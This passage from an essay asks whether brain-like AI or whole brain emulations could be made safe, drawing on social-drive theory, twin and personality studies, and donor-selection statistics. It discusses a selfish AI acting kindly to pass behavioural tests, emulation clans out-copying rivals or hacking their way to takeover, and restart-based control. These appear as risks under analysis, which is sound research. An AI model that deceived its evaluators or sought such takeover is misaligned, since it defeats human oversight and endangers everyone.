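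A fall of 1 SD is plausible. Pasalich and colleagues describe Spanish children in foster care who averaged about 0.9 SDs higher in callousness than other boys and 1.2 SDs higher than other girls. Some of that difference may be genetic, since parents who lose custody of their children may pass on a tendency to callousness. But these children still had bodies, schools and adults looking after them, and a brain-like AI's upbringing could easily be stranger than theirs.

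The change could also be for the better. Developers might give an AI more patient and consistent care than any human child has had, and raise the average by 1 SD. The copy in a different home would then be worse than average only 2.5% of the time. Developers can't learn from twin studies which of these would happen, because no twin has grown up that way.

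## Which parts of human nature would a brain-like AI need?

The twins and adoptees in these studies all had a full set of human drives, but a brain-like AI would have only the drives that its makers understood well enough to write down and chose to include. Steven Byrnes, who has worked for years on the question of which drives to include, starts by dividing the brain into a large part that learns and a small part that issues rewards.

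### Learning and reward

Byrnes estimates that about 96% of the human brain by volume, including the whole cortex, starts out with nothing useful in it and learns from experience. This part acquires concepts, makes predictions and forms plans. The rest, mostly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains circuits specified by the genome. Some of these circuits issue rewards, which make a person more likely to repeat whatever they were just doing or thinking, or less likely if the reward is negative. For example, after a child touches a hot stove, even the thought of touching it becomes unpleasant.

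Byrnes says that a few neuroscientists agree with him about this division, a few disagree, and a great many have never considered it.

*Social drives 1* (2025) distinguishes innate drives from desires. Drives are circuits that cause rewards. Desires, such as wanting world peace, are learned concepts that have come to seem good because rewards followed them. Engineers could write drives into an AI directly, but the AI would have to develop its desires through learning.

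It is hard to explain how an innate circuit could reward compassion. Hearing that a friend has lost her job can hurt at once, but the circuit contains no concept of a friend or a lost job, because people learn those concepts and each brain stores them differently. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (Byrnes, 2024) proposes a mechanism. Innate detectors respond to human faces, voices and ways of walking. Other circuits learn to predict when the detectors will respond, so that thinking of a person has the same effect as seeing or hearing one. The brain then stops attending to its own bodily feelings for a fraction of a second, and any feeling active at that moment belongs to its picture of the other person. The innate circuits already respond to the brain's own pleasure and displeasure, so they can respond to this feeling too and turn it into a reward.

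Byrnes explains the size of the reward in words and diagrams, which amount roughly to this formula:

reward = arousal × friendliness × the other person's apparent pleasure

Arousal is the brief jolt of alertness on noticing someone, and it is larger when more is at stake, such as when the person is a boss rather than a neighbour. Friendliness is positive for a friend and negative for an enemy, and apparent pleasure is negative when the other person suffers. Because these two values are multiplied, a friend's suffering gives a negative reward and an enemy's suffering gives a positive one.

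Some evidence supports parts of this. *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* cites rodent studies in which small groups of neurons, especially in the hypothalamus, run innate social reactions. Rats will also free a trapped rat, but only if they are on friendly terms with it. Byrnes admits that the rescues could have a simpler explanation, such as rats finding another rat's happy squeaks rewarding. Nobody has yet found the neurons that would control friendliness, and he calls his account of the social circuits speculative.

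### Four social rewards

The same circuit can have different effects depending on whether the other person is a friend and whether they are thinking about you. Byrnes names the four resulting cases.

| | They are thinking about something else | They are thinking about you |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy Reward: it feels good when they are happy and bad when they suffer | Approval Reward: it feels good when they think well of you and bad when they don't |
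| Enemy | Schadenfreude Reward: it feels good when they suffer | Provocation Reward: it feels good to pick a fight with them |

*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026) describes the current version of the plan. Byrnes would give a brain-like AI something like Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward and leave out the two hostile ones. The simplest way would be to fix friendliness at a positive value for everybody. He isn't worried that such an AI would fail to stand up to bullies, since it could work out that stopping a bully helps the victims. But a mind that uses its own feelings to read other people's might not recognise spite if it had never felt any, so it might need a little spite, perhaps only during training, or an artificial substitute.

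Sympathy Reward would be dangerous by itself. An AI that wanted only to maximise pleasure and minimise suffering might put everyone on a heroin drip, whether they liked it or not. People can also easily avoid the pain of sympathising with someone who is suffering, by looking away or by coming to see the sufferer as an enemy or as less than a person. Slaveholders who loved their own children may have done something like this.

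In Byrnes's plan, Approval Reward restrains the AI. People get some of this reward just by imagining how they would look to those they admire, and he thinks this is how they come to take pride in being honest or in respecting other people's wishes. The same drive also leads people to flatter their bosses and hide their mistakes. What people learn from it depends on whom they admire. In Mississippi in 1850, a young man who wanted his neighbours' approval could get it by buying slaves. Developers could at least choose whom the AI admires.

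Choosing an honest person for the AI to admire might not be enough, because the AI would be rewarded for seeming honest to that person, and Byrnes thinks seeming honest is easier to learn than honesty. He prefers to start from something the AI enjoys for its own sake. An AI that disliked confusion and loved understanding things might come to admire others who feel the same, and so take pride in finding the truth and telling people about it. He calls the result "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd AGI" (artificial general intelligence). It would advise people on how to protect the world from more dangerous AI. Byrnes acknowledges that he is describing part of his own temperament. He expects the plan to fail, but favours it because the alternatives look worse to him.

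How strong each drive is matters as well as which drives the AI has. If sympathy is too strong, it overrides everything else, and if it is too weak, it does nothing. Byrnes thinks there must be a workable range in between, but he doesn't know where it is.

### Intelligence without compassion

Byrnes often mentions high-functioning sociopaths, by which he means roughly the psychopaths in the surveys. Some of them plan well and succeed in demanding jobs, so a brain can evidently be intelligent without being compassionate. He also argues that a brain-like AI would be easier to build without compassion, because compassion needs extra code that nobody yet knows how to write, so the first brain-like AI would be ruthless by default.

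The existence of psychopaths is much better evidence that a brain-like mind can lack compassion than that it would lack compassion by default. Psychopaths are a small minority, and most people who grow up with the human design do become compassionate. The claim about the default depends on Byrnes's theory that compassion comes from special circuits. Psychopaths are good evidence against the view that any mind clever enough to understand suffering would come to care about it, since many of them understand other people well enough to manipulate them.

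In an exchange headed *What's your take on why Approval Reward was selected for*, a reader asked why evolution didn't make everyone a sociopath. Byrnes answered that an ideal selfish planner wouldn't need Approval Reward, because it could act as if it had the drive only when that served its interests. He compared the drive to curiosity, which leads people to investigate things for their own sake, though a perfect planner would investigate only when that was useful. On this view, compassion is part of how evolution happened to build humans, and engineers who build intelligence another way shouldn't expect it to arise automatically.

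Engineers would need to know what psychopaths lack in order to copy it into an AI. *Social drives 2* (2025) suggests that the root cause of psychopathy is low arousal. Arousal multiplies all the social rewards, so low arousal would weaken all of them without weakening other drives, such as hunger. This would explain why psychopaths readily seek pity, which most people find embarrassing. It would also mean that an AI with every social circuit in place could still behave like a psychopath if its arousal were set too low.

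A 2018 study by Drayton and colleagues suggests a different cause. They showed 106 male prisoners pictures of a figure and some dots, and asked how many dots the prisoners could see. Most people answer more slowly when the figure would see a different number, apparently because they can't help taking its point of view. The higher a prisoner scored for psychopathy, the less the figure's differing view slowed him down. But when prisoners had to report what the figure could see, their own view interfered just as much whatever their score.

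Psychopaths may be callous because they don't automatically take other people's point of view. Or, as Byrnes has suggested, they may never have formed that habit because they don't find it rewarding to think about other people. The first explanation implies that a brain-like AI would need to represent other people's viewpoints automatically, and the second that it would need stronger rewards for thinking about people. In his 2026 notes, Byrnes recommends making it rewarding for the AI to pay attention to people, which might help in either case.

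### Can engineers adjust one drive without changing another?

Differences between people look like useful evidence about which human drives can be separated. If some people are compassionate but care little about being liked, and others are the reverse, the two drives would seem to have separate controls, and engineers could strengthen one without changing the other. *Social status part 2/2* claims that every innate drive is much stronger in some people than in others. It also describes a drive to feel feared, which a brain-like AI could presumably do without. Byrnes hopes to work next on explaining personality differences by how strong such drives are in each person.

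But traits can vary separately even when they come from the same circuit. In Byrnes's theory, one circuit produces both compassion and the wish to be liked, so engineers looking for a separate control for each would find only one. The circuit often fires when somebody makes eye contact with you. They are thinking about you at that moment, so you learn to want to be liked. When the circuit fires because you glimpse someone across the street, they are thinking about something else, and you learn to want them to be happy. Suppose it fires 100 times a day, equally strongly, in each of two people. If the other person is thinking about them in 90 of those cases for the first and 30 for the second, the first will probably care much more about approval and the second will probably be more compassionate.

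Traits can also be correlated without sharing a circuit. If arousal multiplies several separate drives, people with one strong drive will tend to have other strong drives too, much as the dark traits overlap. Engineers could give each drive its own multiplier in software, so the correlation wouldn't prevent them from changing one drive at a time.

The same behaviour may have different causes in different people. One reader told Byrnes that they had almost no empathic concern or guilt, but a very strong wish to be liked. Low arousal can't easily explain this, because it should weaken the wish to be liked too. Byrnes suggested that the reader might have the missing feelings without noticing them, or might have learned to shut out sympathy because it once hurt so much. The reader remembered overwhelming emotions in childhood and thought something like the second had happened. This is one person's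 account, but if it is right, engineers who turned sympathy up too far might get an AI that avoids noticing suffering.

Natural variation can't test the plan to remove hostility, because nobody is known to regard everyone as a friend all the time. A reader of *Social drives 1* objected that people can feel compassion for an injured enemy soldier and admire a rival's courage, which a single friend-or-enemy setting doesn't easily explain. Replying to a similar point, Byrnes suggested that people may switch quickly between seeing someone as a friend and as an enemy, depending on what they are paying attention to. If human hostility depends on more than one setting, locking that setting to "friend" in an AI might leave some hostility in place or remove something useful along with it.

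### What does the genome specify?

How much engineers would have to copy depends on how much of human values the genome specifies. Under shard theory, which the AI alignment researchers Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed in 2022, the genome supplies only fairly crude reward circuits. Values are tendencies that people learn from those first rewards and that particular situations bring out. Pope and Turner argue that genes can't directly make people afraid of death, because the concept of death ends up in different neurons in different people and the genome therefore can't specify a connection from it to fear.

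The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller objected in the same year that shard theory was too close to a blank-slate view of the mind. Genes have no access to a finished spine either, he pointed out, but they still build spines, because gene variants that build slightly better ones spread. He also cited twin research, including a 2015 review of 17,804 traits, mostly behavioural, that found an average heritability of 0.49. The heritability of many traits rises as children grow up, whereas Miller thought shard theory implied that it would fall as experience accumulated.

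In reply, Pope guessed that genes explain about half of the variation in a typical trait, including values. Shard theory is about how genes influence values, and makes no strong prediction about how much. Byrnes gave the example of a person who likes a certain brand of chocolate, a certain river and a certain neighbour. There is clearly no gene for liking that river, but genes that affect taste or the sense of beauty will influence thousands of such likings. He also wasn't surprised that heritability rises with age, since people need time to come across the ideas that suit their innate rewards.

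Pope and Byrnes seem right that heritability can't show whether genes specify values themselves or only the rewards from which values grow, because twins would resemble each other either way. The twin data would refute the claim that genes hardly matter, but Pope and Turner don't make that claim.

Miller's other argument is harder to dismiss. Evolution may have given people many specialised mechanisms, such as those for recognising relatives or catching cheats, that a short list of rewards would leave out. Byrnes's view is somewhere in between. He thinks the innate reward circuits are quite intricate and might take thousands of lines of code to describe, compared with millions or billions for everything an adult wants.

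Both views are discouraging for engineers. If Miller is right, they have a great deal to copy and can easily miss something important. If Pope and Turner are right, they have less to copy, but more depends on experience, and an AI's experience would be unlike a child's. Miller also cites an argument by Leda Cosmides and John Tooby that the genome leaves out whatever the environment reliably supplies. Every child meets solid objects and other people, so genes can build a brain that needs both to develop properly. Even a perfect copy of the innate part would then be incomplete without the right surroundings.

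### Raising the AI in a loving home

Jilk and colleagues (2017) suggested that developers should identify human social drives, build them into a brain-like AI, and then bring it up much as a good family brings up a child. The drives have to come first because upbringing can't supply them. As the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued, a child's tendency to return kindness is part of the child's design. An AI that wants only paperclips will still want only paperclips after a loving upbringing. People have also tried raising wolves and chimpanzees as members of the family, and some of those people have been badly injured.

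Byrnes agrees about the order and thinks a loving home would probably work, but he doubts it is practical. If a brain-like AI ran 1,000 times faster than a person, it could have 20 years of experience in about a week. But if it also needed 5,000 hours of live conversation, that would take about 30 weeks, day and night, and competitors who skipped it would finish first. Developers might save time by letting several copies talk to different people at once and merging what they learned.

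Another possibility is to have the AI watch sped-up videos of people. Byrnes thinks children learn more about social life by watching than Westerners tend to assume, and cites anthropological evidence that deliberate teaching is rare in most cultures. But in his 2026 notes he says videos could produce Sympathy Reward but not Approval Reward, because nobody in a video is reacting to the AI. Approval Reward, the drive that is supposed to make the AI honest, would therefore need live people. In the Bucharest foster-care trial, responsive carers seemed to help boys most, which also hints that live contact matters.

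A brain-like AI would keep learning after its release, so Byrnes thinks the choice of drives matters more than the upbringing. The upbringing could still have lasting effects if the AI did something irreversible early on, or edited its own code to keep the values it had at the time.

### Two arguments for safety

Developers could argue in two ways that an AI with human-like drives would be safe. The easy argument, as Byrnes presents it, is that the AI lies within the human range in every respect, so what we observe in humans will also apply to it. The estimate that 1% to 10% of adults would be unsafe to copy could then serve as a starting point, and developers wouldn't need to know how compassion works. The hard argument needs a theory of how innate drives and experience combine to produce values. With such a theory, developers could predict what a combination would produce even if it has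 never occurred in a human. Byrnes says that this would take a textbook, which nobody has written.

A partial copy can't rely on the easy argument. It would probably have no human body and no childhood in a human community. Its makers would only partly understand the innate circuits; Byrnes realistically hopes to understand perhaps the 20% that accounts for 80% of human social behaviour. Some differences from humans would be deliberate. Each apparent improvement, such as leaving out spite, would make the evidence from humans less relevant, because no survey of humans has included anyone like the resulting AI.

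The AI may not need to resemble people in every respect. Lacking a sense of smell, for example, would presumably not make it more dangerous. The easy argument could therefore still hold in a weaker form, if the AI resembled people in every respect that affects its values. But to know which respects those are, developers would need at least part of the theory that the hard argument requires. They might not need all of it, since they would only have to explain the effects of the differences between the AI and people.

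Even that could be very difficult. Many of the Romanian adoptees were too friendly with strangers, although it would have been natural to predict that neglected children would be wary of them. A brain-like AI would differ from people in many more ways than these children did. If its values depended on 20 features of human nature, and developers had a 95% chance of getting each one right independently of the rest, they would have only about a 36% chance of getting all 20 right.

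Another difference would be greater intelligence, since engineers might give an AI ten times as many simulated neurons as a human brain could hold. Byrnes sees no obvious link between intelligence and goodness in people. The mathematician Emmy Noether was brilliant and apparently very kind, while the physicist William Shockley was brilliant but, in Byrnes's view, not at all kind. Even a strong link among humans would be poor evidence about a mind so far outside the human range.

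Developers could also test the AI in a sealed environment and inspect its internal workings, but Byrnes doubts that this would be enough without a theory. A selfish AI that acted kindly whenever doing so served its interests could get the same score on a behavioural test as a kind one.

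## Does emulating a carefully chosen person solve the problem?

An emulation avoids most of these difficulties, because its makers copy an adult and don't need to know which drives made that person decent. Heritability doesn't matter either, because the donor has already grown up. A mind grown from the genetic design of a donor at +2 SDs would on average reach only about +0.8 to +1.0, but an exact emulation would start at +2.

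The remaining risks are that the donor was never at +2, that the copy is inexact, and that the donor's character changes after copying.

### Emulation first

Salamon sees emulation as a temporary stage, since emulated researchers could design other kinds of AI faster than living ones can, and as a platform for doing that work safely. The United States was about four years ahead of its nearest rival in building an atomic bomb. A project with the same lead, running its emulations at 1,000 times human speed, would have 4,000 subjective years to work on safety. Its managers could also restart the same person from a saved copy, test them repeatedly, and give them a narrow role in a tightly controlled system. Salamon compares this to the panopticon, a prison designed so that guards can watch every inmate, and thinks moral objections might rule it out.

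Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, responds to Bostrom's worry about two dangerous transitions, first to emulations and then to AI built from scratch. Eth agrees that the second is more dangerous but argues that fast, clever and ethical emulations would handle it better than we would. Eth considers the first fairly safe because the world already has billions of human-level minds, none of which has taken over, and because the brain's messy design would make it hard for an emulation to improve itself quickly. Psychologists and psychiatrists also know how to look for antisocial tendencies in a human mind, but nobody has comparable experience with an alien one.

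The researcher David Dalrymple, known as davidad, has proposed a crash programme to emulate people before 2040. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* (2023), a dialogue that includes Dalrymple and Anders Sandberg, describes the appeal as running alignment researchers faster instead of making them more productive. Dalrymple estimated that one method of scanning a brain within ten years would need about 600,000 microscopes, at a cost of $120 billion. An X-ray method might cost $3 billion, but only if the shapes of brain cells reveal enough about the proteins in them.

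In *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, Cole Wyeth (2025) makes a more philosophical argument that a more capable mind can be aligned with a less capable one. If someone scanned their own brain and ran a faster copy, the copy would probably still care about the original. Wyeth is confident that a typical emulation would care at least a little about its original, and thinks near-perfect alignment is possible for some people but not all.

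Wyeth rejects the idea of "human values" that everyone shares and wants each copy to serve one person. A copy could meet that standard without being benign, since a tyrant's emulation might look after the tyrant very well and still harm other people. Everyone else's safety therefore depends on whom a copy serves and who else gets one.

### How far the technology has come

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes a simulation, which gives the same outputs as the original, from an emulation, which gives them for the same internal reasons. A language model trained on someone's diary can imitate their style, but if you ask it about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it will probably make one up. The same problem would apply to morals, because most donors have never faced or written about the situations in which a powerful copy would have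 to choose.

Researchers have complete wiring diagrams only for very small animals. In September 2026, Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced a map of a male fruit fly's whole brain and nerve cord, the largest brain map so far. In March 2026, the company Eon Systems showed a software copy of a fly's 139,255 neurons making a simulated body walk and groom itself. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) notes that the simulated fly can't form memories.

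After the September map came out, people on social media made virtual flies play video games. Mineault (2026) explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* why these are not uploaded flies. A wiring diagram gives the number of connections between neurons, but not how strong each one is or how each neuron responds to its inputs, so programmers have to guess or fit these. Many of the demonstrations also trained extra software on top of the fly's wiring, and that software was mostly responsible for the flies' performance.

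Zanichelli and colleagues report that the largest volume of human brain mapped in comparable detail is about one cubic millimetre, in which people have fully checked 104 neurons. Stanford University plans to build a "digital twin" of the human brain. According to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), the project would train a model on five years of new data, and there are doubts about whether it is feasible or useful. A model trained to match recordings would probably be a simulation in any case.

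*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* (2026) concludes that human emulation will almost certainly arrive after artificial general intelligence. Even with superintelligent help, it would take about another year, because slicing, staining and testing tissue takes time. The memo also estimates that one emulation would need around 20,000 high-end AI chips, cost $40,000 an hour, and run at no more than about five times human speed. At that speed, a four-year lead would provide at most about 20 subjective years. Developing emulations first therefore looks unrealistic unless governments halt other AI development for years. If they did, the choice of donor would matter a great deal.

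### Judging the donor

The most detailed selection procedure comes from Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Uploading Brain into Computer*, who drew on how the first astronauts and the donors to the Human Genome Project were chosen. They would advertise worldwide for volunteers aged 21 to 65. Applicants would first fill in a form and write a short essay. They would then answer questionnaires on personality, values and intelligence, which should be rather long and tedious to put off people who aren't serious. The remaining candidates would live with each other and the researchers for as long as the budget allowed.

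The ideal donor would be compassionate, averse to conflict, good at getting along with people and not very interested in power. Feygin and colleagues would exclude anyone with a serious brain injury, a conviction for a violent crime, or a diagnosis such as narcissistic personality disorder or schizophrenia. They would also exclude the project's staff and their relatives, who might feel pressured to volunteer and whom the researchers couldn't judge objectively.

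Checking for convictions would catch few dangerous people, since most of the assaults admitted by the high scorers in Nero and colleagues' study had apparently not led to a conviction. Selection would therefore depend mostly on the questionnaires and the observation.

Suppose a test correlates at 0.5 with how benign people really are. About one person in 740 scores +3 on it. By the formula used earlier for twins, these people's true scores average +1.5 with an SD of 0.87, so about 4% of them are less benign than the average person. The table also covers weaker tests and assumes, as before, that 1% to 10% of adults would be unsafe to copy.

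| Correlation of the test with true benignness | Chance that a candidate at +3 is worse than average | Chance of being dangerous, if the worst 1% of people are | Chance of being dangerous, if the worst 10% of people are |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no selection) | 50% | 1% | 10% |
| 0.15 | 32% | 0.25% | 4.0% |
| 0.3 | 17% | 0.04% | 1.1% |
| 0.5 | 4% | 0.0005% | 0.07% |

Even a weak test helps quite a lot, because the project can reject nearly everybody. But a correlation of 0.5 is optimistic. Employers have used integrity tests for decades to predict theft, absenteeism and other misconduct at work. In 1993 Deniz Ones and colleagues put the correlation between test scores and such behaviour at 0.47, using many studies by the companies that sell the tests. Chad Van Iddekinge and colleagues applied stricter standards in 2012 and got 0.32. Their estimate was 0.42 when employees reported their own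 misconduct, but only 0.15 when the researchers used employers' records.

The true value is probably between 0.15 and 0.42. Employers don't notice most misconduct, which makes the tests look less accurate than they are. But people who flatter themselves on the test will probably also do so when asked about their misconduct, which makes the tests look more accurate than they are. Experiments with money suggest a low figure. When Isabel Thielmann and colleagues pooled many of them in 2020, honesty-humility, one of the better predictors, correlated at only about 0.2 with generous or cooperative choices. As with twins, this is partly because a single choice is a noisy measure. All these studies concern fairly petty behaviour, and nobody has tested whether any questionnaire can predict who would enslave people.

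Combining several methods should work better than using one. If four measures each correlate at 0.3 with true character and at 0.2 with each other, their average would correlate with true character at about 0.47. This is the best argument for a long procedure like the one Feygin and colleagues propose, as long as the stages don't all have the same errors.

Faking might distort every assessment of a candidate. Scott Birkeland and colleagues found in 2006 that job applicants score about 0.45 standard deviations higher than other people on conscientiousness and emotional stability. If every applicant exaggerated by the same amount, the ranking wouldn't change. But manipulative people are probably more willing to exaggerate, and candidates for emulation would have a much stronger incentive to do so than job applicants, because they would be competing for a place in history.

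Suppose 100,000 people take a test whose scores have a correlation of 0.5 with the trait it measures, and 1,000 of them are manipulators the test is meant to keep out, with true scores of −2.5 SDs. About 134 of the ordinary applicants will score above +3 SDs. If the manipulators answer honestly, practically none of them will. If faking adds 2 SDs to their scores, about 5 will. If it adds 3 SDs, about 75 will, and they will make up more than a third of the top group.

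Living with the candidates would expose some who were pretending, since it is hard to keep up an act for months. But they would know that researchers were watching, and people in the dictator games were much less generous when nobody could see their choice.

The applicants wouldn't be typical people either. In 2007 Thomas Carnahan and Sam McFarland placed newspaper advertisements for "a psychological study of prison life", and otherwise identical ones that didn't mention prison. Those who answered the prison version scored higher on aggression, narcissism, Machiavellianism and the wish to dominate, and lower on empathy. An advertisement offering to turn someone into an immortal and possibly superintelligent being could easily attract a worse group. If volunteers were on average just 0.5 SDs less benign than other people, 6.7% of them would be more than 2 SDs below the population average,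 instead of 2.3%. Tedious questionnaires might make this worse, because the most ambitious applicants would be among the last to give up.

Any scanning method now in prospect would also destroy the brain. Feygin and colleagues plan lifelong support for the donor, which assumes the donor survives. If scanning killed the donor, the project would have to choose among people who were already dying or who wanted to be uploaded more than they wanted to live. Some of them might be heroic, but it would be hard to tell them from people who would do anything for power or immortality.

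Eth is more hopeful, and argues that most people would rather upload somebody more ethical than themselves, especially while the technology is new and the public is debating who should go first. That is plausible for a public project, but less so for a private one whose founder has paid for the equipment. Eth acknowledges that unethical people might have the means to upload themselves.

Looking for candidates would probably work better than waiting for them to apply. Someone who gave a kidney to a stranger ten years ago, or who sheltered refugees at some risk, can't have done so to be selected. This evidence would lose much of its value as soon as the project announced its criteria. It also comes from ordinary life, so it can't show how the person would behave with vastly more power.

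### When the copy is slightly wrong

Eth thinks small copying errors might not matter, because the brain is resilient to small disturbances. Many people do remain recognisably themselves after losing a good deal of brain tissue to strokes or surgery. But some injuries barely affect intelligence yet change how a person treats others.

The best-known cases involve the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area behind the forehead just above the eyes. In 1985 Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described a successful accountant, known as EVR, who had lost much of this area when surgeons removed a tumour. His IQ remained well above average, but he couldn't keep a job, lost his savings in a business with a disreputable partner, and divorced twice within a few years. When Jeffrey Saver and Damasio later tested his moral and social reasoning, he did as well as healthy people or better. EVR wasn't violent,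 but his case shows that someone can know how to behave, and explain it very well, without behaving that way. An emulation with a similar fault could pass a written test of its ethics.

Larger studies suggest that aggression is one possible result. Jordan Grafman and colleagues (1996) studied American veterans with head wounds from the Vietnam War. Of those with damage to the frontal lobes, 14% had got into fights or damaged property, compared with 4% of veterans without head injuries. Most of the injured men did not become violent, and soldiers who suffer head wounds may have differed from other soldiers before they were injured.

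Frontotemporal dementia provides stronger evidence, because it strikes people who have behaved normally for fifty or sixty years. The disease destroys the frontal and temporal lobes, and its behavioural form often begins with a change of character rather than memory loss. Madeleine Liljegren and colleagues (2015) searched the records of 2,397 patients at an American clinic for illegal behaviour, such as theft, trespassing, unwanted sexual advances and violence. They found it in 37% of patients with the behavioural form and 8% of those with Alzheimer's disease. Most of the offences were not violent. Mario Mendez and colleagues (2005) reported that such patients often know, and can say, that what they are doing is wrong, but show little concern about the consequences.

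A careful lifelong record is therefore no guarantee once the brain changes. Most of the possible errors in emulation would affect many parts of the brain at once. If programmers get the behaviour of one type of receptor slightly wrong, for example, the error will occur everywhere that receptor does, so the result would be more like a permanent drug than a local injury.

Drugs can change conduct too. Many people with Parkinson's disease take dopamine agonists, which mimic the brain chemical dopamine. Daniel Weintraub and colleagues (2010) surveyed 3,090 patients and found compulsive gambling, shopping, eating or sexual behaviour in 17% of those taking these drugs and 7% of the rest. The patients kept their memories and most of their character, but a fairly simple chemical change had made some of them do things they would not have done before.

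*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* argues that the greatest danger lies in the rules by which connections between neurons change over hours and days. Neurons' millisecond-scale responses are fairly well understood and seem robust. The slower rules depend on genes, hormones and sleep, and researchers can't watch individual connections change in a living human brain. An emulation with slightly wrong rules might seem normal at first and then drift into a different personality. One with no such rules, like the simulated fly, couldn't form new memories, so it couldn't do years of research. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* compares this outcome to the patient H.M., who lost the ability to form new memories after brain surgery.

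Developers could compare the copy's behaviour with what friends and family remember of the donor. But if the scan had killed the donor, they couldn't test whether the copy and the donor would act the same way in a new situation. A few weeks of normal conversation would also be unlikely to reveal a fault that takes years to show.

### Would the donor's character last?

Even a perfect copy will go on changing, as people do. In 2000, Brent Roberts and Wendy DelVecchio pooled 152 studies that had measured people's personalities more than once. For measurements about seven years apart, the correlation was 0.31 in childhood, 0.64 at around age 30, and 0.74 between ages 50 and 70. Some of the apparent change is measurement error, so personality is more stable than these correlations suggest. The average person also becomes somewhat more agreeable and conscientious with age. This evidence favours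 a middle-aged donor, even though a younger one might learn faster.

Over longer periods the results are mixed. Mathew Harris and colleagues (2016) found no significant correlation between teachers' ratings of 174 Scots' characters at age 14 and ratings of their characters at 77. But 14 is young, and different people did the second rating. Duane Alwin, Ronald Cohen and Theodore Newcomb (1991) followed women who had become more liberal at Bennington College in the 1930s. Nearly fifty years later, they were still far more liberal than other educated women their age. Many had chosen liberal husbands and friends, who helped keep them that way, and an emulation might lose that kind of support immediately.

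People are also poor at predicting such changes. Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson (2013) asked more than 19,000 adults either how much their personality and values had changed over the past ten years or how much they expected them to change over the next ten. At every age, people reported more change than people ten years younger predicted. A donor who sincerely promises never to want power may therefore be wrong.

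The errors from judging, copying and ageing compound. Suppose the test correlates at 0.5 with the donor's true character, the donor's character at 0.9 with the copy's, and the copy's at 0.7 with its character some years later. If the errors are independent, the test correlates with the final character at 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.7, or about 0.32. A donor who scored +3 would then lead to a mind that is worse than average 16% of the time, compared with 4% from judging error alone, and below −2 about once in 1,000 times. This assumes that faults and ageing are as likely to improve the copy as to make it worse, and the evidence from brain damage gives us little reason to expect that.

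None of the human studies covers more than about sixty years. At 1,000 times human speed, an emulation would live through sixty years in 22 days. At 100,000 times human speed, as in Bostrom's scenario, it would do so in just over five hours. It would then live the rest of its fifty thousand years at ages no human has ever reached. At five times human speed, sixty years would take twelve years, which would at least give people time to notice a change.

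Salamon mentions the remedy of saving a copy of someone at a good moment and restoring it whenever they start to feel differently. This would limit drift, but each restart would erase whatever the copy had learned since, except what it had written down. The method would also give enormous power to whoever decided when to restart the copy. Salamon jokes that Big Brother could use it to keep people's goals from changing.

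### One donor or many?

The alternative to emulating one person is to upload several and rely on the decent ones to restrain the others. Feygin and colleagues suggest a diverse group, partly so that people from different cultures will accept the emulations. They would also prefer to upload a team of AI safety researchers together, in case one of them goes wrong.

Suppose each donor has a 2% chance of being dangerous, independently of the others. With eleven donors, the chance that at least one is dangerous is 1 − 0.98¹¹, or 20%. The chance that a majority, at least six, are dangerous is about one in 37 million. Eleven copies of one donor are either all safe or all dangerous. The table compares eleven different donors with eleven copies of one, and also shows the results if each donor has a 10% chance of being dangerous.

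| | At least one dangerous | A majority dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven copies of one donor, 2% risk | 2% | 2% |
| Eleven different donors, 2% risk each | 20% | 0.000003% |
| Eleven copies of one donor, 10% risk | 10% | 10% |
| Eleven different donors, 10% risk each | 69% | 0.03% |

Using more donors therefore raises the chance that at least one is dangerous, but makes it much less likely that there is nobody to stop them. Which effect matters more depends on whether one dangerous emulation can defeat ten decent ones. On the 2% figure, eleven donors are safer than one only if a dangerous emulation would succeed less than about 9% of the time. If it would usually succeed, for example because attacking is much easier than defending, uploading one person would be safer.

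Wyeth proposed emulating more than ten people once the technology was well tested, and eventually perhaps everyone, in reply to a reader who worried about uploading cruel people. If some turned out to be sociopaths, the others would have to band together and enforce norms, as people do now, and Wyeth expects the decent majority to win.

People do manage this fairly well, but partly because no individual is much stronger than ten others. The same reader also worried about a company that refuses to limit itself to faithful copies. It could redesign minds to hold a million things in working memory, or to split and merge, and it would outcompete a company that kept its emulations human. *3. Uploading*, an essay from a series on AI and ethics, argues that emulations are no more aligned with each other than people are, so self-improvement could become a race in which the winner rules everybody.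 An honest emulation that had raised its IQ to 1,000 would be helpless against one with Stalin's morals and an IQ of 10,000. The essay concludes that an aligned AI more intelligent than any of the emulations would need to police them, which means solving the alignment problem first.

Selection could favour ruthless emulations even without a dramatic race. If one of the eleven is willing to copy itself more often than the others think right, and its numbers rise 10% relative to theirs in each round of copying, its copies will outnumber all the others combined after 25 rounds. Salamon warns that clans of copies of one person, which would find it easy to cooperate, could take over in this way or by hacking. Eth describes a slower version, based on the economist Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em*, in which employers copy whichever emulations make the most money. Any advantage from choosing ethical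 donors might then disappear. The effect needn't be all bad, since Hanson also expects profitable workers to be patient, law-abiding and trustworthy, at least in the sense that employers care about.

Wyeth answers that the decent emulations could prevent this. They could ban reckless modifications, or find ways to improve themselves with little loss of safety, and they would only need a modest head start to keep control of most resources. This is possible, but they would have to agree on rules early and detect anyone who secretly makes copies. A single authority controlling the computers at the start would help a great deal.

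The calculation also assumes that the donors' faults are independent. Several bad donors may pass the same test by giving the same manipulative answers, and a copying error would probably affect all the copies. Even a 1% chance of a shared fault that makes most of the copies dangerous would be about 370,000 times the one in 37 million in the example. With more than a handful of donors, nearly all the remaining risk would therefore come from shared faults.

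The donors might also share a culture. Eleven kind and honest people chosen from the free families of Mississippi in 1850 would probably have included several slaveholders, and the group might have enforced the rules of slavery on any member who objected. In experiments by Herrmann and colleagues, letting players punish each other nearly doubled cooperation in Boston but had no effect on it in Muscat, so the power to enforce norms doesn't guarantee good ones. Donors from many societies would be less likely to share blind spots, but they might also find it harder to agree on what to punish.

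## Is a machine that imitates people as safe as the people it imitates?

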